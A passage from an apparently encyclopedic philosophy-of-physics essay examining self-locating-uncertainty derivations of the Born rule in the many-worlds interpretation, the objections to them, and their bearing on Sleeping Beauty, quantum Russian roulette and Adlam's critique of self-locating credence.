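The first equality holds because ♥ accompanies ↑ under the original wiring, and the third because ♥ accompanies ↓ under the reversed wiring. The second and fourth follow from the principle, because Alice and each display have the same joint state under both wirings if one ignores the other display. Up and down are therefore equally probable. For probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, Sebens and Carroll let the environment divide the up branch into two equal parts and use a third display to show that all three branches deserve the same credence.

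The argument may look circular, because physicists usually justify the reduced density matrix by the Born rule. In *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*, Carroll and Sebens (2013) also state the principle without the reduced density matrix, as the requirement that changing only the environment must not change the probabilities. They call the principle well motivated but not beyond doubt, and the derivation provisional.

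### Is there one Alice or two?

The second display can drop out of the calculation in this way only if Alice is in the same physical state in both branches. But Sebens and Carroll also need there to be two Alices, so that she can be uncertain which branch she is in. They therefore hold that when the wave function branches anywhere, everything in the universe branches, and that people on Earth are almost certainly splitting all the time because of events in the Andromeda galaxy.

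Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, objects that nothing in the quantum state requires two observers. One can write the observer's state once, outside a bracket containing both results, or multiply out the bracket and write it twice. The two expressions are equal and differ only in notation. Kent finds it more natural to say there is one observer who has not yet interacted with the result. He also asks how she can be ignorant of which branch she is on if the division into branches is partly our choice, and in which reference frame a distant measurement is supposed to split her.

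McQueen and Vaidman agree with Kent, since this is a case of what they call absent uncertainty. They add that the proof also fails if Alice really has split into Alice↑ in one branch and Alice↓ in the other. The original wiring pairs ♥ with Alice↑ and ♦ with Alice↓, while the reversed wiring pairs ♦ with Alice↑ and ♥ with Alice↓. These are different joint states of Alice and the second display, so the principle no longer requires her to have the same credence in ♥ under both wirings.

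Sebens and Carroll can answer that real observers always go through a period of uncertainty, because a measuring device, or even an observer's eye, becomes entangled with its surroundings in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a thought takes tens of milliseconds. But the proof still fails, because if Alice is her cognitive system, she has not yet split, and if her eyes count as part of her, her two states differ.

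Sebens and Carroll can also defend branching everywhere. They argue that if only the affected parts of the world split, then whether an unaffected piece of a detector has split depends on whether one regards it as part of the detector or as a separate object. They deny that distant events physically affect Alice, because her reduced density matrix stays the same. They can reply to Kent's question about reference frames that the number of copies may depend on the frame but the probabilities do not. These answers make global branching harmless, but they also make it harder to see how it could create ignorance. Sebens and Carroll say that Alice can assign probabilities because she is allowed to distinguish two copies of herself, but being allowed to describe one person as two does not give her a fact to be ignorant of.

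A better answer would strengthen their principle so that each subsystem's location doesn't matter either. Suppose assistants carry the sleeping Alice and the second display to room A if the spin is up and to room B if it is down. There are then two Alices on any way of counting. Reversing the wiring only exchanges the contents of the rooms, so if location is irrelevant, her credence in ♥ stays the same and the derivation works for equal amplitudes. Unequal amplitudes would require splitting one of the Alices between two rooms, which brings back additivity. The repaired proof would also rely on the symmetry of space, much as McQueen and Vaidman's does.

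### Do McQueen and Vaidman need Alex to be both split and unsplit?

Gao (2025), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Ground the Born Rule?*, raises a similar objection to McQueen and Vaidman's proof. Alex can be uncertain only if he has branched. But Gao argues that each branched Alex has a definite local state, in which he either is or is not in the found room, and that his own outcome has probability 1 in this state. The value 1/3 appears only in the mixed state, the reduced density matrix with both terms. Gao holds that a mixed state describes an observer who has not branched, so the proof requires Alex to be both branched and unbranched.

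The formula for region A counts against this. Alex is in the found room in one term and in the ready room in the other, so the formula is a mixed state that describes an Alex who has already branched. In Gao's example, the observer is in the same ready state in both terms, which is Sebens and Carroll's case. He replies that in the spatial version the observers are separate people from the start. That is true of Alex, Bob and Charlie, but Alex also splits between two rooms.

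Gao adds that the mixed state makes false predictions. An observer who has seen spin up is certain to see it again if she repeats the measurement, but the mixed state gives this a probability of only 1/2. Once she has seen the result, however, she should use only the term of the mixed state that matches it. Before she looks, 1/2 is the right credence for each result, and she can still be certain that a repeated measurement will agree with the first.

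A more modest version of Gao's point survives. McQueen and Vaidman say that a person's experience depends on the wave function of her own world, but their proof makes Alex's credence depend on the state of region A in all the worlds together. Local supervenience has to refer to this larger state, because a distant measurement can change the state within one world. The proof is consistent, but it relies on Alex taking account of a twin he will never meet, which the physics does not require him to do. Vaidman's extra postulate is meant to supply that requirement.

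The universe as a whole might be in a mixed state, so that its complete description would be a density matrix. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Chua and Chen (2025) find that self-location can justify the Born rule in that case too.

### Worlds with freak statistics

Whatever the status of these proofs, physicists believe the Born rule because it matches their records. In the many-worlds interpretation, though, some observers have records that don't match it. Suppose an experimenter repeats a measurement 1,000 times and outcome A has a measure of 1/3 each time. The worlds in which A occurs at least 500 times have a total measure of about 10⁻²⁷, but if each sequence of results counts as one world, they make up slightly more than half of all worlds. The only reason to disregard them is therefore their small measure, and this is a reason only for someone who already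 connects measure with credence.

Albert asks why such a record should surprise anyone or count against the theory when the theory guarantees that someone will see it. McQueen and Vaidman reply that he confuses deducing a probability rule from the theory with confirming one. Deducing a rule requires considering all the worlds, but confirming it requires only the records we have, which fit the Born rule.

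Meir Hemmo and Itamar Pitowsky ask why our frequencies should be a better guide than those in a freak world, where observers also have records and perhaps a rival theory with its own symmetry proofs. McQueen and Vaidman answer that laboratory statistics are a small part of the evidence. The sky is blue because air molecules scatter blue light with a much higher amplitude than red, and we need the Born rule to get from those amplitudes to what the eye absorbs. An experimenter who recorded 500 A results would have good reason to doubt the rule if she knew nothing else, but a glance at the sky involves a vast number of photons, all behaving as the rule predicts. She should probably conclude that her experiment was faulty or that she had been extraordinarily unlucky.

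This does not help observers in worlds where astronomical observations also show the wrong statistics. McQueen and Vaidman suggest that such worlds may not support life, and they doubt that anyone there could construct a reasonable theory of nature. If such observers do exist, their evidence will mislead them whatever rule of reasoning they use.

Collapse theories also allow freak records, which their defenders dismiss as improbable. An observer who accepts the Probability Postulate can do the same, because before she looks, her credence in finding at least 500 A results is about 10⁻²⁷, the same as in a collapse theory. A many-worlds theorist is certain that some observers will be misled, while a collapse theorist can hope that none will be, but this difference does not affect how strongly the record supports one probability rule over another. Finding A about 333 times favors the postulate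 over branch counting, which predicts about 500. Greaves and Wayne Myrvold argue more generally that the existing data support the postulate as strongly as they support the Born rule in other interpretations, but Albert, Kent and Huw Price disagree.

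## What does the measure imply for Sleeping Beauty and other self-location puzzles?

In the sleeping-pill experiment, each world contains one sleeper, so weighting worlds is the same as weighting the people she might be. The two weightings differ when one world contains several people, or several moments in one person's life, that feel exactly alike from the inside. The best-known case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga introduced to the academic literature in 2000.

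### One coin, three awakenings

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday after giving her a drug that erases her memory of the first awakening. Beauty knows the plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

"The coin landed heads" is an uncentered proposition, one that is true or false regardless of who considers it and when. "Today is Monday" and "I am in the tails world on Monday" are centered, because their truth depends on who thinks them or when. Someone could know every uncentered truth about the universe and still not know which centered propositions are true of her.

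Elga's answer is 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. He also points out that because they wake Beauty on Monday whatever happens, they could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If they told her it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the toss would still be to come. So heads-on-Monday is as credible as tails-on-Monday, tails-on-Monday is as credible as tails-on-Tuesday, and each gets 1/3.

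David Lewis argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. It was 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. On his view, she assigns 1/2 to heads-on-Monday and 1/4 to each tails awakening. If she learns that it is Monday and updates in the usual way, her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, although the researchers may not have tossed the coin yet.

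Vaidman, in *Probability and the Many Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2001), presents work he did with Simon Saunders in which a photon meeting a half-silvered mirror replaces the coin. If we call the two results heads and tails, the states on the two days are

Monday: √(1/2) |heads, awake⟩ + √(1/2) |tails, awake⟩

Tuesday: √(1/2) |heads, asleep⟩ + √(1/2) |tails, awake⟩.

When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities, each in a world of measure 1/2. If her credences are proportional to these measures and add up to 1, heads gets

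(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3.

Suppose the mirror is uneven, so that heads has measure 2/3 and tails 1/3. The same method gives heads a credence of (2/3)/(2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2, whereas David Lewis's reasoning would give 2/3.

Vaidman thinks the quantum coin also removes Lewis's objection to Elga's answer, which is that Beauty changes her mind about an uncentered proposition without any uncentered evidence. In the many-worlds interpretation both results occur, so "the photon was reflected" is short for "the photon was reflected in this world", which is centered. He argues that the same answer applies to ordinary coins, because a quantum coin is as fair as a coin can be and Beauty should not treat the two differently.

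### Two weeks of sleep

Vaidman also argues for 1/3 without using quantum mechanics. Suppose the researchers run the experiment every week for a hundred years and Beauty never knows which week it is. About 2,609 awakenings will follow heads and 5,218 will follow tails, so she should give heads a probability of about 1/3. The weeks are all alike, so Vaidman argues that not knowing the week can't make a difference, and 1/3 must be right for a single week too.

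He sharpens this with a two-week version. Lewis's rule gives each of the four sequences of tosses a credence of 1/4. If both coins land heads, every awakening is a heads awakening. If one lands heads and the other tails, one awakening in three is. The total is

(1/4)(1) + (1/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(0) = 5/12,

which differs from the 1/2 that Lewis gives for one week. Vaidman instead weights the sequences by their numbers of awakenings (2, 3, 3 and 4 out of 12) and gets 1/3 again.

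Telling Beauty which week it is would not fix Lewis's rule. The rule still assigns heads 5/12 of the credence it gives to first-week awakenings, so a separate experiment in another week affects her opinion of this week's coin. A halfer (someone who answers 1/2) can avoid the problem by giving each week half of the credence in every sequence. But then, if one coin lands heads and the other tails, the single heads awakening gets as much credence as both tails awakenings together, though all three feel the same to her.

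### Does a second awakening count twice?

The quantum argument for 1/3 needs more than the Probability Postulate, which makes credence in an outcome proportional to the total measure of the worlds with that outcome. The heads world has half the measure, so the postulate read literally gives heads 1/2. To get 1/3, Vaidman has to assign measure to awakenings and count the tails world's full measure for each of its two awakenings. One could instead divide that measure between them, which would give each 1/4 and leave heads with 1/2.

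Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, objects that Vaidman drops the term in which Beauty is asleep and rescales what remains. Zhang calls this "double normalization", because the squared amplitudes already add up to 1 as probabilities of worlds and the coin splits the world only once. Zhang compares the mistake to one by the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert, who thought the chance of at least one head in two tosses was 2/3 because he stopped the game at the first head and treated the three possible endings (heads, tails-heads and tails-tails) as equally likely.

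Zhang is right that the postulate does not say how to count awakenings. But in d'Alembert's example, the two endings that follow a first tail exclude each other, so they have to share its probability. Beauty's two tails awakenings both happen, however, and the dispute is about whether they should share the measure of their world.

Dividing the measure also causes a problem if the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday. There is then one Beauty in each of two worlds of equal measure, as in the sleeping-pill experiment, so the postulate gives heads 1/2. Zhang's credences give heads 2/3, which Zhang accepts. With a quantum coin, this departs from the Born rule in a case with one observer per world. Anyone who accepts the postulate for Monday, updates in the usual way and treats the two tails awakenings alike must give heads 1/3 before learning the day. "Double halfers" avoid this by giving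 heads 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns the day, but they have to abandon the usual rule for updating, which Zhang wants to keep.

Betting doesn't settle the matter. Suppose Beauty can buy a ticket at each awakening that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. By the Behavior Principle, which weights successor worlds by measure, her policy breaks even on Sunday when

(1/2)(1 − p) − (1/2)(2p) = 0,

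so p = 1/3. But she buys two losing tickets in the tails world, and if the researchers honored only one ticket per world, the price would be 1/2. Zhang makes a similar point with a game that pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails. A third of the long-run winnings come from heads, but nobody would conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3.

Berry Groisman, who has co-written with Vaidman on this problem, illustrates the ambiguity with a box of balls. Someone tosses a coin repeatedly, adding one green ball for each heads and two red balls for each tails. After many tosses, half of the tosses have added a green ball, but only a third of the balls in the box are green. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is more like drawing a ball from the box, while Zhang thinks it is more like putting one in. The many-worlds interpretation supports Groisman's view, because both results have happened and Beauty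 can only be ignorant of which awakening she is in.

### A second coin

In his 2006 preprint *Quantum Sleeping Beauty*, Peter Lewis argues that believers in many worlds must be halfers. He begins with a case without a coin, in which Beauty wakes on Monday and, after the drug, again on Tuesday. Like an observer who branches, she has two later selves who each remember Sunday and are cut off from each other. Many-worlds theorists say that an observer facing an even split should act as if only one of the two results will occur, each with a probability of 1/2. Lewis sees no reason to treat Beauty differently, so he thinks she should act as if a coin will decide which day she wakes. In the full problem, tails then works like a second toss that decides the day. She expects one awakening whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

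In *The measure of existence of a quantum world and the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2013), Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman reply that a second quantum coin would change the measures by splitting the tails world into two worlds of measure 1/4, with one awakening in each. Without the second coin, both awakenings are in a single world of measure 1/2.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Credence in heads |
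|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two coins | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Lewis anticipated the appeal to amplitudes and answered that they have no bearing on whether one can assign probabilities before the branching. But they do affect what Beauty's later selves are worth to her on Sunday. Under the Behavior Principle, a promise of a dollar at every awakening is worth two dollars in Lewis's case without a coin, but would be worth one dollar if a quantum coin determined which day she woke.

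Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *A thirder and an Everettian* (2008), object that there is only one branch in the case without a coin, so Beauty should be certain on Sunday that she will wake on both days. They suspect that Vaidman might have to deny this because he bases probability on later ignorance, and they would count that against him. But Vaidman's experimenter also expects both results before a measurement, so Vaidman can say that Beauty likewise expects both awakenings.

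### Copies within a world

Sebens and Carroll reach a credence of 1/3 in heads by combining two principles. Their separability principle gives equal credence to the Monday awakenings in the two worlds. For the two days in the tails world, they strengthen the principle so that moving a subsystem in space or time doesn't change the credence in being in it. Swapping the two physically identical Beauties then changes nothing, so these awakenings also get equal credence. With a second quantum coin, their method gives heads 1/2. Their general rule assigns each observer the squared amplitude of her branch and divides by the total for all the observers she might be. They credit Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman with essentially the same rule.

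This rule treats ordinary copies differently from quantum successors. Unlike branching, copying adds to the total measure. Someone waking on one of Vaidman's three identical Earths should bet on being on the original at odds reflecting a probability of 1/3, and no arrangement of the copies could make that probability 1/10. A quantum measurement with three results, however, can divide credence in any proportion.

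An observer can therefore be almost certain that she is in a world with a tiny measure, if that world contains enough copies of her. If tails has a measure of 1/1,000 and leads to a million indistinguishable awakenings, while heads leads to one, the weights are 1,000 for tails and 0.999 for heads, so Beauty should be 99.9% confident of tails. This is tolerable with a quantum coin, because all the awakenings exist and she is judging which one is hers. With an ordinary coin in a single world, she would be almost certain that an unlikely event had happened, just because it would have led to many awakenings. Vaidman's claim that she should treat the two coins alike is much harder to accept here than with a fair coin and one extra awakening.

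Sebens and Carroll apply the rule to cosmology, where a branch may contain a rapidly growing number of observers. If the number grows as e^(ωt) while the branch's amplitude shrinks as e^(−γt), the measure shrinks as e^(−2γt), so the total weight is finite only if γ is greater than ω/2. Otherwise, the rule gives no definite probability.

### Quantum Russian roulette

Suppose a quantum device instantly kills a player in worlds with 5/6 of the measure and gives her a prize in the rest. Peter Lewis argued in 2000 that a believer in many worlds should agree to play such a game, because she is sure to have a successor who survives and collects the prize. Vaidman answers that the large measure of the worlds with dead successors is a good reason not to play.

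Self-location does not provide this reason. The dead have no credences, and the survivor can be certain, even before she opens her eyes, that she is in a world where she survived. The method that excluded the sleeping Beauty from the calculation also excludes the dead player. If the probability of an outcome before the measurement is just the credence that all her successors will share, her probability of survival is 1. The survivor is also the only successor who can have wishes about the bet, and she will be glad that she played.

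The Behavior Principle does better, because it applies to worlds whether or not anyone in them can form a credence. Let V be the value the player places on the rest of her life and G the value of the prize. Refusing is worth V and playing is worth (1/6)(V + G), so she should play only if G is more than five times V. A player in a single world with a 1/6 chance of survival would reason the same way. But the principle doesn't settle how bad death is for her. If she cared only about how well her surviving successors fare on average, she would play, so to have a reason to refuse she must count the life missing from the other worlds as a loss.

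Self-location can be brought back in indirectly. If the device waited a minute before killing the player, she would have two successors during that minute, neither of whom would know the outcome, and each would have a credence of 5/6 that she was about to die. Sebens and Carroll argue that a decision that is right for any period of uncertainty, however short, should remain right when there is no such period. If so, the player should refuse even when death is instantaneous. But this argument still requires her to care, before the game, about a successor who will not exist after it.

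### Is any self-locating credence required?

Emily Adlam's *Against Self-Location* challenges the assumption behind these calculations, that some credences about one's place in the universe are more rational than others. Adlam uses "possible world" in the philosopher's sense of a complete way things could be, so Vaidman's whole universe with all its branches is one possible world. A centered world is a possible world together with a particular place, time or observer in it.

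Adlam calls self-locating uncertainty superficial if the candidate locations belong to different possible worlds, and pure if they all belong to the same one. A woman who wakes without knowing the time has superficial uncertainty, because in each possible world she woke at one particular time, which depended on biological processes. If Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, his uncertainty is pure, because he can know everything about the world except which of the two he is. The same is true of Vaidman's sleeper if she knows the quantum state of the universe. Adlam holds that only the laws of probability constrain credences in pure cases.

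One of Adlam's arguments, about betting, adapts an example from David Albert. Five copies of a woman wake with body masses roughly proportional to 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each must bet on which number is hers. Since they are subjectively identical, they will all bet the same way. They should bet on 1 if they want as many winners as possible, but on 10 if they care about winners in proportion to their mass. No experiment could show that either policy is correct, because the credences follow from their decision about whose winnings matter. Adlam concludes that such credences only express how much one cares about each person one might be.

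Adlam also rejects the appeals to symmetry made by Sebens and Carroll and by McQueen and Vaidman. We can treat all of a needle's angles as equally likely if someone drops it blindly on a floor, but not if she aims at the cracks, even though the needle and floor are the same. Whether the angles are equally likely depends on the process that selects the outcome, and no process places an observer in one branch rather than another. The symmetry of Alex, Bob and Charlie's three sites belongs to the process that creates all the observers, so for Adlam it does not determine which of them Alex should expect to be.

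If Adlam is right, the Behavior Principle survives only as a preference that people may adopt, and those who do can still refuse to play Russian roulette. The Probability Postulate becomes optional, and an observer who prefers branch counting makes no mistake. Adlam also concludes that pure self-locating credences cannot help to confirm a theory, which would damage Vaidman's position more than any verdict about Beauty. For Beauty, Adlam favors the double halfer's answer. But with a quantum coin, heads and tails belong to the same possible world, so Adlam's view does not require Beauty to have any credence in heads. This treats a quantum coin differently from an ordinary one, although Vaidman wanted to treat them alike.

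Vaidman's best reply is that his postulate is an extra law, not a demand of reason alone. Collapse theories need something similar, since logic does not require anyone to match their credences to physical chances. Adlam would answer that chances describe a process that selects an outcome, and argues that no law could fix pure self-locating credences, because some of them would then be rationally compelling. That argument is circular when used against someone who proposes exactly such a law. But Vaidman's reply also has the drawback that two universes could have the same quantum state throughout their histories, and so contain the same observers with the same records, yet differ in what those observers ought to expect.
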